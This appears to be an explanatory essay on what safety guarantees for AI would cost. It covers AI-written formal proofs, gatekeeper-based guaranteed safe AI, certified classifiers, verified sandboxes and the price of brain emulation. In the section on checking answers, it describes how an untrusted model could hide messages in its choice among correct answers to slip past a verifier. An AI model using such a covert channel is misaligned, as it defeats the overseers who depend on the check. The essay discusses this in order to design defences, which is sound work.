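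The best indication of price comes from mathematics. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) asked Claude to turn a recent paper on financial mathematics into a machine-checked proof in Isabelle, the proof assistant that the seL4 team used. Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines in three weeks on an individual subscription, though it needed many encouragements to keep going. Traytel admits to being "quite clueless" about the subject. At the seL4 team's average of 10,000 lines per person-year, that many lines would have taken ten person-years. The comparison is very rough, because Claude may use more lines than a person would and proving a theorem differs from proving a program correct, but even a tenfold error would leave a large saving.

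Cheaper proofs should also make maintenance cheaper. Agents can repair a proof of 6.5 million lines or write a new one without anyone having to understand it. Each update would then take mostly computing time, as long as the specification stayed the same.

The performance penalty may disappear too. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved their results about Signal's existing code without modifying it, so the verified library runs exactly as fast as before. The builders of seL4 and CompCert had to write new software and then persuade people to switch to it. Neither step is necessary if AI can verify the software people already use.

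Demand for verification is probably rising as well. Anthropic argues that because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, the usual defences are no longer enough. Galois' essay says that nobody has verified GCC because the benefit wouldn't justify the cost, and AI is now changing both.

### What a cheap proof leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose the engineer who wanted the larger of two numbers forgot to require that the result equal one of the inputs. If neither number is negative, a program that adds them would meet the specification, because the sum is at least as large as each. The checker would be right to accept the proof, even though the program doesn't do what the engineer wanted.

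The results on the open-source libraries have similar limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which the tests feed data into the libraries, and only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that returned the wrong answer could still pass. This guarantee is much weaker than seL4's, and Claude could prove it at so many points partly because the existing tests supplied the specifications.

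Most software lacks a specification that would be useful for verification. Galois' essay argues that useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They also tend to describe a system with a clear boundary, have the agreement of its designers and users, and change little as the system develops. Compilers, kernels and cryptographic libraries fit this description. With enough money, people could have verified GCC even without AI, because they know what a compiler should do. But nobody can state precisely what a web browser should do, and according to the essay, even billions of dollars probably wouldn't solve this.

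The essay hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". The results from 2026 fit this well. Besides the Signal proofs, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. In both cases, experts had already worked out in detail what the software should do. AI has removed much of the expense, but there is less evidence that it can write a specification for software that has never had one.

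A proof can also be valid but not apply to the code that runs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate some of the company's software into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but point out that it doesn't establish that the software is correct, because the proofs are about a mathematical model that may differ from the code. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and modelling become the bottleneck.

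Proving properties of the machine code itself, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, narrows this gap but doesn't quite close it, because the proof still depends on a description of how the processor behaves. Errors can also occur in the software underneath. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified version of zlib, written in Lean, revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that Lean programs need to run. As with CompCert, the bug was just outside what the proof covered.

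People therefore still have to check the specifications and assumptions. The Signal proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of these, including the description of the processor. That is three times as many lines as all of seL4's C code. The processor description should be reusable for other programs, but each program needs its own specification. If experts can review only so many specifications a year, their reviews will limit how much software can be verified, however fast AI writes the proofs.

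### Software around an AI model

An AI model runs inside a large amount of ordinary software. An operating system controls its access to files, a sandbox restricts what its agents can do, and other programs guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Engineers know how to specify much of this software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that strictly separate components and use formally verified communication protocols to protect the weights and users' data. RAND considers the design feasible with existing technology, but its restrictions on connections and software updates would limit it to uses such as national security.

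A different type of proof could help outsiders check which model a developer is using. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. The provider first commits to a model and can't secretly substitute another later. Anthropic suggests that the proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. They might also make it easier for rival developers to agree on a safe design, since each could check that the other was still using it. But the proofs show only which model gave an answer, not whether that model is safe.

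The model itself is much harder to verify than the software around it. Engineers could prove that a program does a neural network's arithmetic correctly, but the proof would not show whether the network's answers were honest or its advice dangerous. The obvious specification, that the model should never cause serious harm, fails nearly all of Galois' criteria. It isn't mathematically clean, it has no clear boundary, and people disagree about what it means.

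Verified containment is still worth having. If AI can verify existing security software without slowing it down, even a developer that thinks its own models are fairly safe has little reason not to adopt the verified version. But a verified sandbox only enforces the permissions that people set. If a model is allowed to send emails, the sandbox will let it send them regardless of what they contain.

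## The performance penalty of AI systems with safety guarantees

Guaranteed safe AI aims to do more than a verified sandbox can, by checking the likely consequences of each action before the AI system takes it. The check takes labour and computing time, and it prevents some useful actions. The size of this performance penalty depends mainly on how well people can model the system's surroundings and define harm.

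### One decision through a gatekeeper

An AI system might decide every hour how much power to send down a transmission line. Sending more earns more money, but an overloaded line can overheat and fail. In the workflow Dalrymple proposed for ARIA, a gatekeeper has to approve each action before the system can take it.

Engineers first need a world model that predicts how fast the line heats at each load, how the weather cools it and what happens to neighbouring lines if it fails. Frontier models can draft much of it, but people have to audit it because every later step relies on it. This takes skilled labour, and more is needed whenever the grid changes enough to make the world model wrong.

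The specification then limits the probability of harm, for example to a 1 in 1,000 chance that the line overheats in a given hour. Such a limit is fairly easy to write for a power line, but for many other tasks nobody can write one, so the operator has to give up the task or use a substitute measure of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that normally tracks harm well may stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it. Even a perfect gatekeeper would not detect this, because it checks actions only against the specification.

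The AI system now proposes an action, say 900 megawatts. Dalrymple's workflow would adapt a frontier model to make its behaviour easier to verify, for example by pruning it or training a smaller network to imitate it. This may make the model less capable.

Next, the system needs a certificate, a proof that according to the world model 900 megawatts keeps the risk below the limit. Finding the proof takes computing time, and if the search runs out of time, the operator can't take the action even if it is safe. An hour is probably long enough for a power line, but a car that has to brake has only a fraction of a second.

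A formally verified proof checker then examines the certificate, which is usually much quicker than finding it. If the certificate fails, or if sensors show the line behaving in ways the world model didn't predict, a simpler backup controller takes over. Some designs make the proof easier by requiring only that the backup could still bring the line to safety after the next step or two. The backup has to be cautious, so the operator loses output whenever it controls the line.

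### Stronger and weaker guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Some of the levels are:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world (5) |
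| Specification | People's intuitive judgements (1) | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier | Improvised tests (1) | A search for failures that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8. A level 8 verifier searches for failures and gives a figure for how much it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier proves an upper limit on the chance of failure, but people may be unable to follow the proof.

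One system can combine several levels, such as a precise model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it. The looser model might list everything a pedestrian could plausibly do without saying how likely each action is. The proof then has to hold for every listed action, so a car would have to drive as though each pedestrian might step into the road. A guarantee is therefore possible even when people's behavior is hard to predict, but the system has to be more cautious.

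### How a less certain model costs useful actions

The power line shows how this caution adds up. Suppose that the chance of overheating must stay at or below 0.1 per cent an hour, and that the true chance may exceed the model's estimate by some maximum amount, the error bound. The gatekeeper allows an action only if the estimate plus the error bound stays within the limit. The numbers are invented:

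| Power sent | Estimated chance of overheating | Largest error bound at which the gatekeeper allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 0.01% | 0.09 points |
| 700 MW | 0.02% | 0.08 points |
| 800 MW | 0.04% | 0.06 points |
| 900 MW | 0.07% | 0.03 points |
| 1,000 MW | 0.12% | Never allowed |

With an error bound of up to 0.03 points, the operator can send up to 900 megawatts. The limit falls to 800 megawatts at 0.05 points, or 11 per cent less, and to 600 at 0.09 points, a third less. Above 0.09 points, the gatekeeper rejects every action and the backup controller takes over. The line is no more dangerous when the error bound is larger, but the engineers know less about it.

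A stricter limit requires a better model. If the operator wanted a chance of no more than 0.01 per cent, a perfect model would allow only 600 megawatts, and even the smallest error bound would rule that out. This is a serious problem for guarantees against catastrophes, because the acceptable limit would be far lower.

Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe according to the model will really be safe for n steps with a probability of at least

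**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

For the guarantee to stay at 99 per cent or above, an ε of 1 in 10,000 allows about 100 steps, 1 in 1,000 allows about ten, and 1 in 100 allows only one. After those steps, the engineers would have to check the model against new data and certify a new plan. A grid controller can work like this, but it would be much harder for an AI system that runs a company or a long research project.

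### What image classifiers lose

Most measurements of the penalty come from image classifiers, which researchers have been trying for years to certify against adversarial examples. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network mislabel them. A certificate shows that no alteration below a certain size can change the network's answer.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains one way to obtain such certificates. Developers build the network so that its scores can't change faster than a known rate, the Lipschitz constant L. The network gives every possible label a score, and the gap between the two highest scores is its margin. The largest alteration that is certain to leave the answer unchanged, called the certified radius, is at least

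**margin / (L × √2)**

If L is 1 and the network scores an image 0.80 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog", the margin is 0.34 and the radius is 0.24. Brau and colleagues show a photograph for which a network of this kind has a radius of about 0.24. An ordinary network labelled the same photograph with a margin of 10.2, but an alteration of only 0.07 reduced that margin to zero.

These certificates need almost no extra computation once the network is trained. The penalty is lower accuracy, because a network whose scores change slowly as the image changes has more trouble telling similar images apart.

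Another approach trains the network so that a separate verifier can certify it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared pairs of networks with the same architecture. The uncertified network in each pair had trained on altered images, which made it hard to fool but gave no guarantee. The certifiable one learned partly from its partner and partly from calculated limits on how far its own scores could move. In the table, an alteration of 2/255 means that each colour value can change by up to 2 steps out of 255:

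| Images and largest alteration | Accuracy, uncertified network | Accuracy, certifiable network | Images both correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| Small photographs in 10 categories, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Small photographs in 10 categories, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Small photographs in 200 categories, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

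The penalty is negligible for digits but large for photographs, and it grows with the size of the alteration. The table understates the penalty because the uncertified networks had already lost accuracy from training on altered images. The best ordinary networks label more than 99 per cent of the ten-category photographs correctly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the gains from a similar training method also require noticeably more computing, either in training or verification.

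On photographs, the certifiable networks were also worse at withstanding known attacks. Under a standard set of attacks with alterations of 2/255, the uncertified network was correct on 72.4 per cent of the photographs and the certifiable one on 68.4 per cent. A customer who trusted those attacks as a test would choose the uncertified network. The certificate adds protection against attacks that nobody has found yet, and it may be hard to persuade customers to pay for that.

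Larger networks have narrowed the gap. Most earlier networks with a limited Lipschitz constant had no more than 32 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built certified networks with up to 2 billion parameters. One of these, trained with artificial images as well, classified 92.7 per cent of the ten-category photographs correctly, and 81.7 per cent were both correct and certified at a radius of 36/255. This radius covers only very small alterations, equivalent in size to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255.

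The gap remains wide on ImageNet, a harder dataset with 1,000 categories. The largest LipNeXt network labels 57.0 per cent of the images correctly and certifies 41.2 per cent at the same radius. At a radius of 1, the figures are 41.0 and 22.4 per cent. The best ordinary classifiers have labelled more than 90 per cent correctly since 2021.

Randomised smoothing can keep more of the accuracy but takes more computing time, because it runs the network on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a noise-based method, and 32.7 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5.

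All these certificates show only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every similar image. The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe researchers who used Dafny to verify one such program and found exploitable errors in an existing one. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified a network on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within the supposedly safe radius.

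### How large a network engineers can verify

Engineers can also try to prove properties of a network after it has been trained. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. When a verifier can't determine whether a unit's input will be positive or negative, it has to consider both cases. Ten such units give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out most combinations by calculating limits on each unit's input, but complete verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

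The annual competition for neural-network verifiers gives a good idea of what is possible. In 2025, each verifier had up to six hours per set of problems, and earned 10 points for a right answer but lost 150 for a wrong one. The competition's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), still calls neural-network verification an open problem.

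Proofs about small networks tend to be more informative about safety than proofs about large ones. One set of problems uses networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Engineers can prove, for example, that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network won't report that the way is clear. Another set uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and concerns only whether altering some of an image's pixels can change the label VGG-16 gives it. LipNeXt is more than ten times larger than VGG-16, and its certificates also cover only small alterations to an image.

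Language models are even harder to certify because they are transformers, whose central component, attention, has no fixed Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of other image classifiers. Researchers have certified some text-processing networks against a limited number of edits to the input, but this would do little to make a chatbot safe, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice in reply to an unaltered question.

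### Controllers that benefit from a safety filter

A safety guarantee can sometimes improve the performance of AI systems that control something. A shield blocks any action that is too risky according to a model of the system's surroundings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) tested shields on an AI system learning to play Pac-Man and on simulated service robots. The shielded systems needed orders of magnitude fewer attempts to learn, presumably because they wasted less time on fatal mistakes.

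*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani et al., 2024) notes that a shield's backup controller often holds up a task because it is cautious and ignores the task's goal. The paper's own shield looks for a way back to safety that also advances the task, and it earned higher rewards than several other methods. Part of the performance penalty thus comes from crude backup controllers, which better engineering can fix.

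Dalrymple hoped for a similar result on something much more complex. One aim of the original programme was to build a controller that had a proved limit on its probability of causing harm and outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation. Pac-Man is an easy case because its rules are known exactly and a good world model takes almost no effort to build. A shield for a real power grid would have to allow for errors in its model, so it would block some safe actions.

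### Checking the answer instead of the model

The performance penalty depends heavily on whether the guarantee covers a whole general-purpose model or one answer to one narrow task. Guaranteeing the whole model is far harder because the guarantee would have to hold for every question anyone might ask it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program between programming languages. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier examines only the result. The model can be any size and doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a translation that violates the specification fails the check.

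Using a verifier to check a model's answers against a specification largely avoids the loss of accuracy that certified classifiers suffer. It also lets the system keep up with mainstream AI, because the developer can use a stronger model with the same specification and verifier as soon as it comes out. The remaining penalties are the work of writing the specification, the time spent on proofs, and the loss of good answers that the verifier can't prove correct.

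The same approach can work for physical systems. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can fully specify what a car's recognition network should do. But it is much easier to write a rule that the car must not hit anything, and engineers can try to guarantee that the whole car obeys it.

An untrusted model might still hide messages in its choice between correct answers. If 1,024 translations all meet the specification, the choice of one can carry 10 bits, and a long program can carry far more. The specification could prevent this by requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The model could then either give that answer or decline, which reveals at most one bit. But few useful tasks have only one correct answer, so this protection would severely limit what the system could do.

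### The dispute over whether the approach scales

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe AI could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees, even as AI becomes more capable. Two of the most detailed critiques of this approach are *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) and *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Supporters have published replies to both.

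Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proof did not cover the rest. Dickson also argues that proving a machine can't make harmful DNA would require simulating the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

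Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse to make a virus if any protein the virus produces might help it enter a human cell. Supporters concede that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Erring on the side of caution makes the guarantee look more feasible, but it also increases the performance penalty.

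Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Supporters answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need to predict the world accurately, so a good enough world model must be possible. But that model might exist only inside a neural network, where nobody could audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate.

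Whether modern AI models are too large to verify is also disputed. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large to verify usefully, and dismisses proofs that ignore the rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Hu and colleagues have since certified LipNeXt, a network with 2 billion parameters, but only for stability, and only because they designed it for the purpose. Rounding errors still matter, since Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its guarantee depend on the arithmetic of the whole process. Supporters mostly agree that the weights of large models are intractable to verify, and would check what a model does instead.

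Dickson also doubts that AI will help build the necessary models in time. Human experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing them, so adding AI systems of roughly human ability may not be enough, and superintelligent AI would come too late. Supporters expect AI assistants to help experts write and correct world models well before then. So far, both sides look partly right. AI has made proofs far easier to produce, which Dickson thought fairly likely, but specifications and models are still the bottleneck even for ordinary software.

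Another objection is that customers can't tell whether a proof describes the system they are using, whether that is a physical machine or an online chatbot. Dickson thinks checking this would require continuous inspections, which frontier developers would probably refuse. Supporters suggest using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system and hardware that reveals tampering. Anthropic now provides part of this by proving which model gave an answer.

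The most important objection for adoption concerns the range of tasks the approach can handle. Hatfield-Dodds expects that verified software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using unverified AI for those tasks. Supporters accept that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. They propose it for power grids, supply chains and some research, and hope that many narrow systems will eventually cover a wide range of work.

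Critics complain that this shifts the argument, because supporters point to well-understood, closed tasks when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to general-purpose AI when they argue that the world urgently needs them. The critics have asked what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover, and neither side has given a figure. That figure would probably be more useful for predicting adoption than any of the penalties measured so far. A grid operator can decide whether a guarantee is worth 11 per cent of a line's capacity, but a company that wants an AI lawyer or manager may find that no guaranteed version exists.

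## What it would cost to run human brain emulations instead of AI

An emulated lawyer or manager would need no formal specification, because it would do roughly what the original person would do. Whole brain emulation therefore avoids the main limit of guaranteed safe AI, and an emulation could in principle do any job that a person can do at a computer. But on 2026 hardware, an hour of an emulation's work would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the first human emulation is probably decades away.

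### What an emulation needs

An emulation needs a scan of a brain, rules for how neurons behave, and a computer large enough to apply the rules to the scan.

The scan shows which neurons connect to which. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers need images with a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. They preserve the brain chemically and cut it into thin slices, which destroys it, then photograph each slice through a microscope and use software to trace every neuron from one slice to the next.

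The rules describe how a neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. In one of the simplest models, incoming signals raise the neuron's voltage, which drains away over time, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron per millisecond. A more realistic model, which follows the sodium and potassium currents through the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand. Even more detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and calculate each one separately.

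An emulation also needs rules for how synapses, the connections between neurons, change with experience, and neuroscientists know much less about these rules. The changes behind long-term memory unfold over hours or days, through chains of chemical reactions that are hard to observe in living tissue. Without these changes, an emulation can't form lasting memories, which would make it a poor employee. An emulation with slightly wrong rules also might not share the values of the person it came from, and those values are the main reason for thinking it safe. Alcohol and antidepressants, for example, alter people's judgement and mood while leaving the brain's wiring in place.

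### Estimates of the computing power

Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires, so estimates of the computing power differ enormously. The standard starting point, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), gives a separate figure for each level of detail. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) instead estimates how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. The most recent figure is from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025).

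| Estimate | What the computer reproduces | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, low | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, middle | The firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, middle | Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, high | The distribution of protein complexes within each cell | 10³⁰ |
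| Carlsmith, median | The brain's performance at tasks | 10¹⁵ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | The firing of each neuron, with up to five compartments per neuron | About 10¹⁹ |

Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals that synapses receive. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to process each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that it is less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed.

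Carlsmith's estimate is weak evidence about what an emulation would cost to run, because it assumes that somebody has written the right software. That software might work quite differently from a brain and have nothing like human values. The estimate is better evidence that mainstream AI can match people cheaply.

Zanichelli and colleagues' figure is closer to what an emulation would need but is probably too low. Their models leave out long-term learning, hormones and other chemical influences on neurons, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. A fully realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five.

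### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain emulation would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, mostly to store the current state of its synapses.

Suppose an emulation uses 2 petabytes of memory and updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, a typical interval. It would have to read all 2 petabytes 10,000 times a second. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the emulation would need about 6 million of them. The arithmetic alone would need only about 10,000 H100s if they ran at top speed, but they reach that speed on the regular calculations of mainstream AI, not on a brain's irregular wiring.

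Most of those updates are unnecessary. If the average neuron fires once a second, most synapses receive no signal in most intervals. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, so in this example it would read only 2 petabytes a second, which about 600 chips could handle. But all 2 petabytes of synapse data still have to fit in the chips' fast memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need 25,000 chips, most of which would do very little arithmetic.

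Event-driven programs also have drawbacks. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that keeping track of a vast number of signals could cancel some of the savings, and that realistic neuron models are hard to make event-driven because their voltages change continuously.

Memory has long been a problem for brain simulation. Carlsmith describes how the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic data for one simulation, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. Hardware progress has widened the gap between how fast chips can compute and how fast they can move data. Every two years, arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over a decade, these rates compound to factors of about 240, 10 and 5.

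Chips designed to imitate neurons avoid some of this by storing data next to the circuits that use it. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, held a million neurons, so 86,000 of them would have as many neurons as a human brain. Intel's Hala Point, a newer system of many chips, has 1.15 billion neurons, so 75 systems would match that count. But neuron counts understate the hardware needed, because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron and a human brain has thousands. Matching even 100 trillion synapses, a low estimate for a human brain, would take about 780 systems.

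### The price of one emulated hour

An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly Carlsmith's median estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of human-level work would cost $2. An emulation, however, needs enough chips to store data on all the synapses. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that even the simplest model of a human brain would need 20,000 GPUs, the type of chip that also runs mainstream AI.

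For comparison, suppose a human specialist costs $100 an hour. An AI agent that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second produces 360,000 an hour, which costs about $11 at $30 per million tokens. The developer also charges for the text the agent reads, so the table uses $50 an hour.

| Worker | Chips | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| Software that needs only Carlsmith's median | 1 | $2 |
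| AI agent | Shared with other users | $50 |
| Human specialist | None | $100 |
| Emulation with 1 petabyte of memory | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| Emulation on Schons' estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Emulation with 3 petabytes of memory | 37,500 | $75,000 |

At Schons' figure, an emulation that worked 2,000 hours a year would cost $80 million a year, 400 times as much as the human specialist and 800 times as much as the AI agent. The assumed prices could be off by a factor of several without changing the ranking. Newer chips have more memory but cost more to rent; about 7,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, for example, could hold 2 petabytes.

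The largest real attempt was much less efficient. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported simulating 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 GPUs, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, mainly because moving data between the GPUs took so long. Simulating an hour of brain activity would have taken 0.9 to 1.7 million GPU-hours. Even at 50 cents an hour for such old GPUs, that would cost about $460,000 to $830,000.

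The Fudan simulation wasn't an emulation either. Schons explains that its wiring was an educated guess based on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and that the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation also averaged only 600 synapses per neuron, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

If the cost of an emulated hour halved every two years, an emulation would take about 17 years to become as cheap as the human specialist. It would take slightly longer to match the AI agent's current price, but AI will presumably get cheaper too.

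### What a scan would cost

Running costs recur every hour, but each brain needs to be scanned only once. Tracing the first worm's 300 or so neurons, in a project published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron at today's prices. Recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, so proofreading, which means correcting the tracing software's mistakes, costs about $1,000 per neuron.

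Proofreading a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million working years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 to $21 billion.

Several techniques have since lowered the expected cost of mapping a brain. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to many times its original size, so researchers can use ordinary light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of colours. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Schons now expects the first complete map of a mouse brain to cost a few hundred million dollars at most, and later ones to cost tens of millions.

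A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons extrapolates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. A shorter overview of the same research, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $70 million for a mouse and $86 billion for a human. To scan a person for $1 billion, researchers would have to reduce the price to about one cent per neuron.

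Some obstacles are more about scale than price. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression can already reduce such data by a factor of 128, so storage is probably the easier problem.

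Even a $100 billion scan would add relatively little to the hourly cost of an emulation if many copies were running. A thousand copies running continuously for ten years would work 88 million hours, so the scan would add about $1,100 to the cost of each hour. But at Schons' figure of 20,000 chips per copy, they would need 20 million chips.

### What the virtual flies can't do

The most advanced work so far is on fruit flies. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The model combined a map of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons with the leaky-bucket rule. It received sensory signals and moved the body, which walked, groomed itself and looked for food. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) reported 91 per cent behavioural accuracy and took this as evidence of how much information the brain's wiring contains.

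That figure covers only a few behaviours. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on an investor's blog, says that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon had to infer which movements the brain's signals would cause. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress. The model also lacks hormones and any mechanism for learning, as the start-up platform Startbase notes, so the virtual fly can search for food but can't remember where it found any.

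The September 2026 map of a male fly, which developers used to play Doom, led to many more demonstrations. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those with available code and found that most did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement, writing that "we have not uploaded flies." In one demonstration, the virtual fly appeared to play a rhythm game, but its developer had trained it on a single track and it made little use of what it saw.

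The fly results are still encouraging for emulation, because a very simple neuron model reproduced some real behaviour. If such a simple model also worked for human brains, the lower estimates of computing power would apply. But walking and grooming depend much less on learning than a lawyer's work does, so the fly results don't test the learning rules that a useful human emulation would need most.

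### Hanson's economy of copied workers

The best-known argument that emulations would be competitive is in the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which supposes that emulations become cheaper to run than people are to employ. A company could then train one excellent worker and copy that worker any number of times. Competition between copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware, which most humans couldn't live on. Employers would choose the most productive originals, so most emulations would descend from a few hundred people. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, and the economy to double every month or so.

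If Hanson's assumptions hold, nobody would have to require or subsidise emulations, because any company without them would go bankrupt. But his argument depends on cheap hardware. At $40,000 an hour, an employer would copy a worker only if the work were worth 400 times a specialist's wage.

Speed is also a problem on this hardware. If the chips exchange signals every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, then at 1,000 times human speed they have only 0.1 microseconds for each exchange. Light travels 30 metres in that time, less than the length of a data centre with 20,000 chips, so Hanson's emulations would need much more compact computers.

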